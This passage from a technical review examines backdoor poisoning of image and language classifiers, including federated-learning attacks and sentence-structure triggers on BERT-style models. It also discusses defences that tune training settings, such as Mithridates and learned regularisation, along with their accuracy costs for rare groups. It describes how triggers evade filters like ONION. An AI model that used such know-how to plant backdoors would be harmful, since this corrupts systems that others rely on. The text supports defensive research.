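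| Attack | Clean accuracy, original | Clean accuracy, recommended | Attack success, original | Attack success, recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3FL | 87% | 80% | 96% | 85% |
| Chameleon | 89% | 85% | 72% | 12% |
| DarkFed | 84% | 84% | 22% | 17% |
| FCBA | 63% | 12% | 53% | 3% |

(These tests include images from the target class, so the baseline for attack success is about 10%.)

The result for Chameleon is the most convincing, because the attack practically disappeared even though the attacker could now adapt. Clean accuracy fell by about 4 points, which means over a third more mistakes. Against A3FL, when the attacker had to preserve accuracy, the settings lowered attack success by 20.9 points and clean accuracy by 2.9 points. They also cut the backdoor's survival from 1,000 rounds, the whole period of the experiment, to 14. But the trigger still worked about three times out of four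 during the attack, so these settings mainly help after the attackers have left.

In the FCBA attack, malicious clients multiply their updates to overpower those of honest clients. With the recommended settings, this left the model barely better than guessing, so the fall in FCBA's attack success isn't useful robustness. Lachnit and Karame report that attack success without a defence fell by 31.3 points on average, but that average includes the FCBA result. Excluding FCBA, the average fall is about 25 points.

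Adding a defence helped in some cases. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates are similar, on the assumption that they are working together. With FoolsGold and the recommended settings, A3FL's success fell from 95.0% to 72.8% and clean accuracy hardly changed. With Krum, which adopts the single update closest to its neighbours, A3FL's success rose from 15.7% to 57.4% and clean accuracy fell from 73.8% to 55.2%. The attacker's better tuning may explain the rise in attack success. Accuracy may have fallen because Krum adopts one client's update after ten epochs on that client's unrepresentative data.

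### How strong were the published attacks?

Lachnit and Karame argue that some attacks look strong in the literature because of how researchers set up the honest clients. They compared the settings in 15 papers on federated backdoor attacks. Nearly all used momentum of 0.9 and most used two local epochs for honest clients, while the malicious clients trained for 1 to 15 epochs.

In A3FL's original experiments, the honest clients' learning rate dropped to 0.002 just as the attack began, so they made much smaller corrections when those corrections mattered most. When Lachnit and Karame held the honest rate at 0.02, attack success after the attack fell by about 42% and backdoor survival by up to 79%. Clean accuracy also fell, by up to 9.7%, so the low rate had a legitimate benefit. Chameleon's original settings also gave higher clean accuracy than the recommended ones, so an engineer who tuned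 for accuracy alone could reasonably have chosen them.

Dao and colleagues found a separate problem in A3FL's published code, which allowed poisoned images to have pixel values that no real image could have. Fixing this made the attack much less efficient. Even so, in their tests with plain averaging, A3FL succeeded 96.9% of the time near the end of the attack and lasted for 299 of the following 300 rounds. A3FL may be weaker than the original papers reported, but it is still a serious attack when the honest clients' training settings don't counter it.

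The share of malicious clients also affects how strong an attack looks. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider 1% to 10% realistic, which puts Lachnit and Karame's experiments at the top of the range. Chen and colleagues found that attacks became less reliable when clients participated at random and differed in data, computing power and connection quality, though several attacks still worked well on CIFAR-10 and on text. Seven of the nine industry platforms they list have no built-in defence against poisoning. Changing the honest clients' training settings is attractive on such platforms because it needs no new software.

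### Who does the extra work?

Lachnit and Karame say that their recommended settings add little or no computation because the model learns faster. It reached 80% clean accuracy in 164 rounds, compared with 247 for the usual settings. But each client selected for a round trains for ten epochs instead of two, so the total rises from 494 local epochs to 1,640, more than three times the work. Fewer rounds mean less communication for the server, but the clients' devices do the additional training.

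Slower devices may not finish ten epochs before the server's deadline. Chen, Zhao and colleagues point out that real systems often give such devices less training, whereas the recommended settings are the same for every client. Letting settings vary freely between clients is also risky. When Lachnit and Karame gave each client random values for all five settings, clean accuracy stayed below 25% in four of six experiments. They did not test the milder case of varying only the number of epochs with device speed.

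## Why is the accuracy cost usually small, and when does it grow?

Settings that weaken a backdoor often lower clean accuracy by only a few points. In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov searched for resistant settings on five image and text datasets. With the settings they found, an attacker had to plant 2.5 to 5.3 times as many examples of an easily learned trigger, and accuracy fell by 1.3 to 3.3 points. But these accuracies are averages over a test set, so they can stay high even when the classifier fails completely on a small part of it.

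### Common patterns and rare ones

Most test inputs follow patterns that many training examples share. In the earlier one-pixel example, a pattern with m training examples gets m/(m + λ) of the weight it would have without regularisation. At λ = 100, that is 99% for a pattern with 10,000 examples and 20% for one with 25. Strong regularisation therefore hardly changes how the classifier responds to common patterns, which determine most of its answers.

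The same arithmetic applies to rare patterns that nobody planted. In the two-group example, 450 clean examples outweighed a smaller poisoned group with a different label. Suppose instead that the large group consists of handwritten 7s and the small one of 1s with a long upstroke, which look much like 7s. At a similarity of q = 0.9 and c = 10, with fewer than 43 of these 1s in the training data, the classifier labels every new one as a 7. The threshold depends on the number of examples and their similarity to the majority, so it is the same for clean examples as for poisoned ones.

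If groups like this make up 2% of the test set, average accuracy falls by at most 2 points, but accuracy within the groups falls to zero.

Real honest groups are easier to learn than planted ones in one way and harder in another. An unusual 1 still resembles ordinary 1s, which share its label and help the classifier get it right. But honest examples vary more than copies of one trigger, so the classifier learns less from each one about the others. In *Mithridates*, resistant settings lowered accuracy on cats even with 500 cat pictures to train on. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the easy trigger needed only about 16 patched images to reach half its maximum success rate, even with resistant settings. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used separate searches, but it suggests that an honest group may need many more examples than a trigger does.

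### The long tail

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) explains why a learner can't safely ignore rare examples. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles. A few are common and many are rare, a pattern called a long tail.

Suppose a subpopulation appears exactly once among n training examples. It may be an outlier so rare that it will practically never appear again, and then learning its label is useless. Or it may make up about 1/n of all inputs, and then learning its label helps classify the subpopulation's other inputs. The learner can't distinguish these cases from one example, so to avoid missing the useful examples it has to memorise the useless ones too.

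Feldman proves a lower bound on what a learner loses by not doing so:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ · (expected number of single examples the classifier gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that appears exactly once in the training data. Feldman calculates it for a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. The minimum error with ten classes is about 15%, and a learner that fits these examples only by chance has an error about 7 points higher.

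The loss depends on how much data there is for each subpopulation. Feldman also considers a learner with limited memorisation, for which seeing an example raises the chance of getting it right by at most one half:

| Subpopulations | Training examples | Lowest possible error | Extra error from limited memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
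| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

If one dataset combines the populations in the first two rows, the smaller population loses more than twice as much accuracy as the larger one. The average loss is only about 1.8 points because five-sixths of the data comes from the larger population.

These results assume that a learner can't work out a rare subpopulation's label from the rest of the data. When it can, the loss is much smaller. In the population in the first row, about 40% of the data belongs to subpopulations with 42 or fewer training examples (calculated from the Zipf distribution, not taken from Feldman's paper). A classifier that failed on all of them would get about 40% of the data wrong, whereas resistant classifiers typically lose a few points of accuracy. Most rare groups in ordinary datasets must therefore be similar enough to common ones with the same label for a classifier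 to work out their label. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also warns that it is unclear how far such theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of their features. A classifier that ignored those examples could fail on the new combinations as well as on the rare examples themselves.

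### Unequal losses from private training

Research on privacy provides some of the clearest measurements of who bears the cost. The clipping and noise in DP-SGD limit how much a model can memorise about any single example. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, reduced the number of 8s in the MNIST training data from 5,851 to 500 and compared accuracy on 8s with accuracy on 2s, which remained common:

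| Training | Accuracy on 2s | Accuracy on 8s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 97% |
| DP-SGD | 98% | 77% |

The 20-point loss of accuracy on 8s lowers average accuracy by less than 0.2 points if 8s are as rare in use as in this training set (0.9% of digits), but by 2 points if one digit in ten is an 8. The measured drop in average accuracy therefore depends partly on the mix of inputs in the test set.

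Accuracy on 8s was 93% with clipping alone and with noise alone, but dropped sharply when the two were combined. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, so the network depended heavily on their gradients. Under DP-SGD, the average gradient for 8s still had a length of 110 after 60 epochs, compared with 11 for the common digits. Clipping cut each gradient to a length of at most 1, which removed far more of the signal from the 8s. The noise then obscured much of what remained, and training for longer didn't close the gap.

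The rare group can also be a group of people. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used DP-SGD to train a gender classifier on 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned faces and 500 of darker-skinned faces, accuracy fell more on the darker-skinned faces.

A group's size alone doesn't determine how much accuracy it loses, however. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports one experiment in which DP-SGD lowered accuracy by 7 points on well-represented classes and by 68 points on an underrepresented one. But on two census datasets, DP-SGD did not always harm the minority more. In one comparison, men lost more accuracy than women, although the model trained without DP-SGD was less accurate for women. The paper suggests that the complexity of each group's data also matters.

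Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, derive a bound that includes both factors. For a small two-layer network, one term in the bound on a group's loss is proportional to

σ / (Λ · p · s)

where σ is the noise level, p is the group's share of the data, s is the strength of the feature that identifies its class, and Λ measures how much of its gradient survives clipping. Halving a group's share doubles this term. A trigger has a small share too, but the attacker can make its feature strong. Noise can therefore harm an honest group with faint features more than it harms a trigger, although clipping reduces the trigger's advantage somewhat.

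Accuracy can also fall on atypical examples of common classes. When Xu and Chen trained a network on MNIST with DP-SGD, many of the digits it got wrong were badly written. Per-class accuracy would not show this, because it averages the badly written 7s with the neat ones.

Pretraining reduces these losses only if the new task resembles the old one. Razmi and colleagues used a pretrained network and lost little accuracy with DP-SGD. Xu and Chen pretrained a ResNet-18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, then trained it further with DP-SGD on rotated ones. Accuracy was 91% without rotation, 66% at 22.5 degrees and 37% at 67.5 degrees. Rotation might also make ordinary training harder, so DP-SGD's noise may not explain the whole drop.

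### More poison requires tighter settings

The cost stays small only while the attacker's group is much smaller than the groups the defender needs. Zhu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate on the film reviews in SST-2 while keeping their tightest bottleneck, a single number:

| Poisoning rate | Clean accuracy, trigger word | Attack success, trigger word | Clean accuracy, sentence structure | Attack success, sentence structure |
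|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 92.53% | 10.20% | – | – |
| 5% | 92.64% | 10.96% | – | – |
| 7.5% | 92.42% | 11.51% | – | – |
| 10% | 92.48% | 11.62% | 91.98% | 42.11% |
| 12.5% | 90.66% | 14.47% | 91.93% | 48.36% |
| 15% | – | – | 91.82% | 53.84% |
| 17.5% | – | – | 91.60% | 61.62% |
| 20% | – | – | 91.65% | 65.90% |

With the trigger word, clean accuracy dropped by 1.8 points at the last step, but Zhu and colleagues give no error bars, so the drop could be due to chance. With the sentence-structure trigger, clean accuracy hardly changed even as the attack grew much stronger, so a defender who watched only clean accuracy would not notice the attack.

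To keep the attack down at 20%, the defender would have to train for fewer epochs or at a lower learning rate, because the bottleneck can't be narrower than one number. Either change would reduce accuracy.

The two-group example shows how fast the required restriction can grow. Solving its threshold for c gives the regularisation needed to ignore m poisoned examples:

c = m(1 − q²) / (q − m/n_c)

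The formula gives the values below for 450 clean examples and a trigger at q = 0.9. The last column shows how many examples an honest group would then need if it were much more distinct from the majority, at q = 0.5.

| Poisoned examples to ignore | c needed | Examples a distinct honest group needs |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 10 | 7 |
| 100 | 28 | 18 |
| 200 | 83 | 45 |
| 400 | 6,840 | 215 |

With up to about 200 poisoned examples, the classifier can still learn distinct honest groups fairly easily. Beyond that, the regularisation needed to resist the poison rises steeply, and at 405 poisoned examples no amount is enough. Honest groups that resemble the majority as closely as the poison does fare worse, because the classifier ignores any that are no larger than the poisoned group.

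Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured a similar rise in the accuracy cost on CIFAR-10, using a trigger that covered 5% of each image. Training settings that forced the attacker to poison 2.5 times as many examples lowered accuracy from 89.3% to 87.2%. Settings that forced a ninefold increase lowered it to 74.5%, and those that forced a hundredfold increase lowered it to 46.9%. Even with the hundredfold increase, the attacker needed to poison only about 0.6% of the data. The same settings protected much better against a single-pixel trigger, which required poisoning 9.4% of the data, but they left the classifier too inaccurate to be of much use.

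### Triggers spread over the whole input

At a poisoning rate of 10%, the sentence-structure trigger worked more than three times as often as the trigger word. Some of that gap comes from ordinary mistakes, which even a clean model makes more often on restructured sentences. But these mistakes can't easily explain why the attack grew so much stronger when the poisoning rate doubled.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the structure trigger is easier to learn because it changes the whole sentence. The kernel example shows why many small changes can help an attacker. Brightening all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.2 where there is room would move a mostly black digit by up to r² = 31, compared with 9 for the white square. At γ = 0.0005 and c = 10, the attacker would then need more than about 185 poisoned examples, rather than more than 319. Limiting how much any one pixel may change would therefore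 do little against a spread-out trigger.

Pretraining may also make such triggers easier to learn. Before training on the poisoned data, a language model has learned little about a meaningless token like "cf", but it already has features that respond to word order and style. Even a small update can then connect those features to the attacker's label. Rewriting a review to add the trigger can also weaken the wording that made it negative, leaving less evidence of the true label for the trigger to outweigh.

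Sentence-structure triggers also cause trouble for defences that filter the data. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, ONION, which removes words that look out of place, cut the trigger word's success rate to 10.20%, but the sentence-structure trigger usually got past it. Sentence structure is also harder to suppress without harming the real task. Film critics use it to express irony and faint praise, so a classifier that stopped responding to it would misread some clean reviews.

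### When the trigger is a natural feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, no method can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature.

In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and kept the label "cat". After training, the classifier was more likely to label a picture of something else as a cat if a hat was added. Someone checking the training data would have seen hats on some of the cats but no wrong labels. Some natural triggers work without poisoning. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and antlers make CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to predict "deer".

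Every defence therefore relies on an assumption, and an attacker who knows it can try to violate it. Some filters rely on poisoned examples forming a separate cluster in the network's internal features, and others on the trigger being small. Defences based on training settings rely on the real task depending on patterns with more examples than the attacker can plant. Khaddaj and colleagues, discussing defences that offer guarantees, consider this last assumption unrealistic for real datasets because, as Feldman argued, many useful features appear in only a few examples.

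Their own alternative is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much one more training example containing it improves the model's output on other examples that contain it:

strength at k = (output with k + 1 such examples) − (output with k)

To estimate this, they trained 100,000 networks for each of eight attacks on CIFAR-10, usually each on a random half of the data. They then removed the 10% of images with the highest scores (20% in one case) and retrained. For the first attack, accuracy on triggered images rose from 19.90% to 85.06%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.64% to 85.05%. Across all eight, clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

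The assumption failed at first for one attack that poisoned 5% of the data. Half the dataset contained so many poisoned images that adding another made no difference, so the measured strength was nearly zero. Training on random 30% samples fixed this, but a defender who didn't know the poisoning rate wouldn't know which sample size to use.

Rare groups of clean pictures can also have strong features by this definition. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed, for which each additional picture quickly improves accuracy. If a dataset contained such a breed and no backdoor, their method could remove the pictures most useful for training. This would lower accuracy on the breed but barely change overall accuracy.

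*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) supports the general argument with a proof that no detector can work against every possible attacker unless the data can take only a very small number of distinct values. The paper adds that detection can still work in specific situations, as successful methods have shown. In practice, a defender therefore needs to work out which attackers they can rule out, such as any who could plant more than a certain number of examples.

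*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) describes a different limit on what an attacker can hide. The attack works only if a network can learn the trigger from poisoned examples, so a defender with comparable examples of triggered inputs can learn to reconstruct the trigger too. This helps once someone has noticed an attack and collected such inputs, but it doesn't help the defender determine beforehand whether cats in hats are an attack or a coincidence.

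A defender who relies on training settings doesn't have to make that distinction, but the settings then suppress both kinds of rare pattern. Feldman suggests regularising some subgroups less than others to even out the losses, but this would give an attacker a reason to plant examples in the subgroup with the weakest regularisation. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest collecting more balanced data, which avoids this problem if the added examples come from a trusted source. For the 40 unusual 1s among the 7s, three more examples would be enough.

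## How can settings be chosen when the trigger is unknown?

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure accuracy at each setting but not the attack success rate, and so can't tell which setting gives the best compromise between the two. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey of methods for removing backdoors, points out that tuning on validation data in this case protects only accuracy.

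Tuning for accuracy alone can pick the most vulnerable model. Of the four networks that Cinà and colleagues trained with 5% of the data poisoned, the most accurate also had the highest attack success rate.

The problem is worse if the validation data comes from the same poisoned source. Suppose 5% of the validation examples carry the trigger and the attacker's label, and two classifiers each get 94% of the clean examples right. The one that ignores the trigger scores about 89%, because its correct answers on the poisoned examples count as errors. The one that has learned the trigger scores about 94%, so ordinary tuning would select it. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) notes that cross-validation has this weakness because it draws validation examples from the training data.

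A set of trusted validation examples removes that bias, but it still doesn't contain the trigger. Written out, the defender wants to choose the combination of settings h that will

minimise S(h), subject to A(h) ≥ A_best − ε

where S is the attack success rate, A is clean accuracy, A_best is the highest accuracy that any combination reaches, and ε is the loss of accuracy that the defender will accept. The defender can measure everything here except S.

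### A trigger that is easy on purpose

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's method, Mithridates, substitutes a known trigger for the unknown one. The defender plants a test trigger, chosen to be easy to learn, in a copy of the training data and looks for settings that resist it.

The test trigger replaces a continuous stretch covering 5% of the input with random values. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the trigger changes about 154 of them, or roughly five rows of pixels in one colour channel. All inputs with the trigger get the same label.

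A larger trigger would be even easier to learn, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that backdoors with triggers covering 5% to 10% of the input are pointless. Adversarial patches, which are patterns optimised to fool an ordinary model, cover 2% to 10% of an image and work without poisoning. A real attacker would therefore use a smaller or subtler trigger, which should take more poisoned examples to learn. If so, every realistic attack would need at least as many poisoned examples as the test trigger does.

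They measure that number with the resistance point. To find it, they train models at increasing poisoning rates and plot the trigger's success rate. Formally, the resistance point is the poisoning rate at which the curve stops getting steeper, but in practice they use the poisoning rate at which success is halfway between its lowest and highest values. The two rates can differ. For example, if success follows p²/(p² + c²), where p is the poisoning rate and c is a constant, the halfway point is at p = c, but the curve stops getting steeper at p = 0.58c, where success is only 25%.

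With the halfway definition, the resistance point is more useful for comparing settings than for identifying a safe level of poisoning, because the trigger already works about half the time at that point.

### The search step by step

1. Search for the settings with the highest validation accuracy. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained 99 models for this.
2. Audit those settings by training 27 models with the test trigger on between 0.001% and 1% of the data. On CIFAR-10, the resistance point was 0.006%, or three images.
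3. Poison the training data at twice that rate and search again, this time with 360 models. Score each one on clean accuracy and on the test trigger's success rate, and choose a combination from the resulting frontier.
4. Audit the chosen settings with another 27 models, using test data that neither search has seen. Then train the final model on the original data, without the test trigger.

If the poisoning rate in the third step is below the resistance point, hardly any model learns the trigger, so the search can't separate good settings from bad ones. If the rate is far above that point, the only settings that stop a model from learning the trigger also ruin its accuracy.

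The defender also has to check that a model trained without the test trigger doesn't already respond to it. The random pattern might happen to work as an adversarial patch or match a backdoor that someone has already planted. If the model does respond, the defender draws a new pattern. In the experiments, a different backdoor in the data didn't affect the measurements.

Some tuning tools can maximise only one number. For these, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov combine the two scores:

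α · (clean accuracy) − (1 − α) · (test-trigger success)

The defender sets α by deciding how much accuracy to give up for a given fall in trigger success. Accepting a 3-point loss of accuracy for a 100-point fall in trigger success gives α = 100/103, or about 0.97, so one point of accuracy counts as much as about 33 points of trigger success.

### Choosing among six settings

Suppose the second search produces these six invented settings:

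| Setting | Clean accuracy | Test-trigger success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 94.0% | 96% |
| B | 93.6% | 71% |
| C | 92.9% | 78% |
| D | 92.3% | 22% |
| E | 91.2% | 9% |
| F | 86.0% | 3% |

Tuning for accuracy alone selects A. If the defender accepts an accuracy loss of up to ε = 2 points, any setting with at least 92.0% accuracy qualifies, and D has the lowest trigger success of those. Reducing ε to 1 point leaves only A and B, and the lowest trigger success available is then 71%. C is never the right choice because B dominates it.

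With ε = 3 points, the defender would choose E. But D still has the better combined score with α = 0.97, even though that score also starts from a 3-point allowance. Moving from D to E lowers accuracy by 1.1 points. Trigger success would have to fall by about 37 points to offset that loss, but it falls by only 13. Under a fixed limit, the defender accepts any loss of accuracy within the allowance if trigger success falls at all, whereas under the combined score the fall must be large enough to offset the loss.

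Small differences in such a table can be noise. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used 4,000 validation images for CIFAR-10. With that many images, an accuracy of 92.3% has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so D's 0.3-point margin over the 92.0% limit could easily disappear on new data.

### What the search gained

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the method with ResNet-18 on four image tasks and with BERT on RTE, the task of determining whether one passage of text implies another. The example counts below are calculated from the published percentages and the sizes of the training sets.

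| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Resistance point | Poisoned examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 92.7% → 90.5% | 0.035% → 0.120% | 21 → 72 | 3.4× |
| CelebA (smiling or not) | 92.8% → 91.4% | 0.031% → 0.121% | 50 → 197 | 3.9× |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% → 86.5% | 0.006% → 0.032% | 3 → 16 | 5.3× |
| ImageNet | 57.9% → 54.6% | 0.004% → 0.010% | 51 → 128 | 2.5× |
| RTE | 70.2% → 68.9% | 0.402% → 1.566% | 10 → 39 | 3.9× |

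The paper's summary gives the gain as 3 to 5 times, which is fair for every dataset except ImageNet. Some of the figures are imprecise. The CIFAR-10 gain of 5.3 times is measured from a baseline of three images, and if the true number were four, the gain would be 4 times. The RTE test set has only about 166 examples, so a drop of 1.3 points in accuracy is about two examples. The CIFAR-10 models trained for only 10 epochs, and the drop in accuracy might be different for a model trained to its full accuracy.

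Of the datasets, ImageNet needs the smallest percentage of poisoned images for an attack to work, but that is about 50 images, compared with only three on CIFAR-10. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that an engineer who finds the resistance point too low could limit how much each contributor supplies or add data from trusted sources. Limiting contributions reduces the number of poisoned examples, while adding trusted data reduces only their share. Souly and colleagues found that in language models the number matters far more than the share.

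### Which settings mattered

The CIFAR-10 search covered nine settings. To estimate their importance, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used fANOVA, a method that divides the variation in a score among the settings that cause it:

| Setting | Range searched | Share for accuracy | Share for resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser (the rule for updating weights) | three types | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Label noise | 0 to 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
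| Learning rate | 0.00001 to 2 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Batch size | 16 to 256 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Gradient noise | 0.00001 to 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Momentum | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Gradient clipping | 1 to 10 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Weight decay | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Learning-rate schedule | three types | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conclude that different settings matter for accuracy and for backdoor resistance. This is clearly true of the optimiser, which matters by far the most for accuracy, and of momentum, which matters most for resistance but hardly at all for accuracy. But label noise, the deliberate mislabelling of some training examples, is the second most important setting for both.

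For resistance, the nine shares add up to only 0.37. The rest presumably comes from how the settings combine, so a defender can't expect much from changing only one. The shares also don't show whether raising or lowering a setting helps. Weight decay had almost no effect in this range, although regularisation strength was the main control in the support vector machines that Cinà and colleagues trained.

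Searching over the network's design as well as the training settings gave a better result than tuning the settings alone. On FashionMNIST, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov included the activation function, the dropout rate (the share of units that training randomly switches off) and the shape of the convolutional layers in the search. The resistance point rose 6.9-fold, from 0.028% to 0.192%, and accuracy fell by 0.9 points, to 91.1%. Tuning the training settings alone gave a resistance point of 0.120% and an accuracy of 90.5%.

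### Are realistic triggers always harder to learn?

The method depends on the test trigger being easier to learn than any trigger a real attacker would use. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov checked this on CIFAR-10 with four other attacks, which they had strengthened so that they needed less poison:

| Attack | Resistance point | Poisoned images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test trigger | 0.006% → 0.032% | 3 → 16 | 5.3× |
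| Faint pattern, correct labels | 0.018% → 0.066% | 9 → 33 | 3.7× |
| Two labels for one trigger | 0.053% → 0.143% | 27 → 72 | 2.7× |
| Single pixel | 0.194% → 0.588% | 97 → 294 | 3.0× |
| Pattern that moves and changes size | 0.256% → 0.776% | 128 → 388 | 3.0× |

All four of the other attacks needed more poisoned images than the test trigger, both before and after the search. The chosen settings also helped against all four, but less than against the trigger used to choose the settings. A defender who quoted the 5.3-fold gain would therefore overstate the protection against other attacks.

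Four attacks can't establish a lower limit on the number of images any attack needs, and the closest of them needed only nine, compared with three for the test trigger. The attack in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, which computes its poisoned images for a particular kind of network, needed eight. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call it an order of magnitude weaker than the test trigger because it needs 0.08% of the data rather than 0.006%, but the 0.08% is a share of a dataset with only two of the ten classes. Against the kernel itself, a single image was enough, so an attacker who knows the architecture may need fewer images than the test trigger does.

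The argument that large triggers are pointless also overlooks the attacker's freedom to choose what a backdoor trigger looks like. An adversarial patch has to be whatever pattern fools the model, and it usually looks strange. A backdoor trigger can be an ordinary object, such as the reading glasses in the face-recognition attack by Chen, Liu and colleagues. An attacker who has to get past a guard as well as a camera might have good reason to plant a large trigger that looks normal.

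Coverage is also a poor measure of how easy some triggers are to learn. A change in writing style affects a whole sentence, and the tests didn't include such a trigger. A defender who worries about one can add it to the final audit, which works with any trigger the defender can generate.

### Estimating vulnerability without poisoned training

Most of the computation in Mithridates is in the second search, which trains hundreds of models on poisoned data. The backdoor learning slope avoids this because it needs only a classifier trained on clean data. An ordinary search for accuracy already trains a classifier at every setting, so the defender only has to add the slope calculation. Cinà and colleagues recommend the slope for choosing settings faster. For their 50 combinations of λ and γ, it would save 50 rounds of training on poisoned data.

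The calculation requires poisoned examples and triggered test inputs, so the defender still has to assume a trigger. Cinà and colleagues calculated the slope with the same trigger they used to measure attack success. Their results therefore don't show whether a slope calculated for one trigger ranks settings correctly for another, as a defender would need it to.

The slope also worked best for support vector machines, which take little computation to retrain on 1,500 images. It was unreliable for deep networks, where avoiding retraining would save much more computation.

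### Learning λ from trusted examples

Other researchers let the data determine how strongly to regularise. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020), in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, assume that the defender has a small set of trusted examples and choose λ to

minimise L(trusted, w*(λ))

where w*(λ) are the weights that result from training on the untrusted data with regularisation strength λ. They don't train a full model for each λ. Instead, they follow the steps of a shortened training run backwards to calculate how a small change in λ would affect the trusted loss, and then adjust λ accordingly.

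They tested this against an attacker who designs the poison to cause as many errors as possible. The attacker knows everything, including the trusted examples and how the defender chooses λ. In one experiment, a small network learned to tell dogs from fish using 512 training images. With weak regularisation, its error rose to 12% when 16.6% of the training data was poisoned. When the defender learned λ, the error rose moderately and levelled off once about 10% of the data was poisoned.

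The best λ rose with the share of poison, though it eventually levelled off in the 2023 study, which poisoned up to 35% of 5,000 training examples. A large fixed λ also resisted the attack but lowered accuracy when there was no poison. A λ chosen in advance on clean data left the classifier vulnerable. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore advise organisations that train on untrusted data to readjust their settings regularly (*Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, 2021).

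On two of the three image tasks, the error was lower with a smaller trusted set. The attacker in these experiments also used the trusted set to design the poison.

The method works because these attacks lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. The trusted examples reveal the mistakes, and the defender raises λ in response. A backdoor causes almost no such mistakes. In the earlier one-pixel case, the trigger pixel is black in every trusted image, so its weight does not affect the trusted loss, and the method would choose the same λ with or without the backdoor.

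The finding that more poison calls for a larger λ carries over in principle. In the two-group kernel example, the regularisation needed to ignore the poisoned examples also rises with their number. But the defender can't tell from clean trusted examples that any such increase is needed.

The defender could plant the test trigger in the training data with false labels, and also add it to the trusted examples while keeping their correct labels. A classifier that learned the trigger would then do badly on the trusted set, and the method would raise λ. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest this kind of validation set for tuning tools that accept only one dataset. Using it with the gradient method might make it practical to tune many settings at once, such as a separate λ for each layer, but neither group tested this.

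### Attackers who know the chosen settings

An attacker can respond to resistant settings by planting more examples. The settings in Mithridates roughly tripled the number needed for the four realistic attacks. The increase matters if each example requires another fake account, but 33 images are still not many.

An attacker can also adapt the poisoned examples to the defender's settings. In the single-example attack by Peinemann and colleagues, the attacker uses the defender's regularisation strength, λ, to construct the example. The attacker also needs to know the training algorithm, the number of training examples and the limits on the size of inputs and outputs, but doesn't need to see any training data. If input size is unlimited, the attacker can offset any λ with a larger example, so tuning λ can't make the attack require more than one poisoned example.

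On standard image, text and tabular datasets, the attack succeeded every time with examples far smaller than the formula in their theorem requires. A limit on input size may therefore have to be tighter than one based on the theorem.

Mithridates doesn't model an attacker who responds to the new settings, except by making the trigger larger. The minimax formulation by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues does model one, because its attacker designs the poison while the defender adjusts λ. An equivalent test for backdoors would let the attacker optimise the trigger against each candidate setting, which would multiply the computation the search needs.

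### What the search costs

The two searches and two audits require training 513 models, about five times the 99 needed to search for accuracy alone. At 8 to 10 minutes per model, CIFAR-10 takes roughly 70 to 85 hours on one graphics processor, or a working day on the nine that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used. An ImageNet model took 170 minutes, so they stopped unpromising runs early. They also note that a defender can reuse the resistance point later instead of repeating the first search.

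Training a very large model hundreds of times is impractical. A defender could search for settings on a smaller model and use them on the large one, but attack success differed by about 30 points between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 under the same settings at a 5% poisoning rate. The defender would at least have to repeat the final audit on the large model.

Dedicated defences also have settings to choose. Anti-backdoor learning, for example, needs a loss threshold and a share of examples to isolate. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* found that the performance of most methods for removing backdoors varied with the attack, dataset and model, so settings that worked in one experiment may fail in another.

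### Later work

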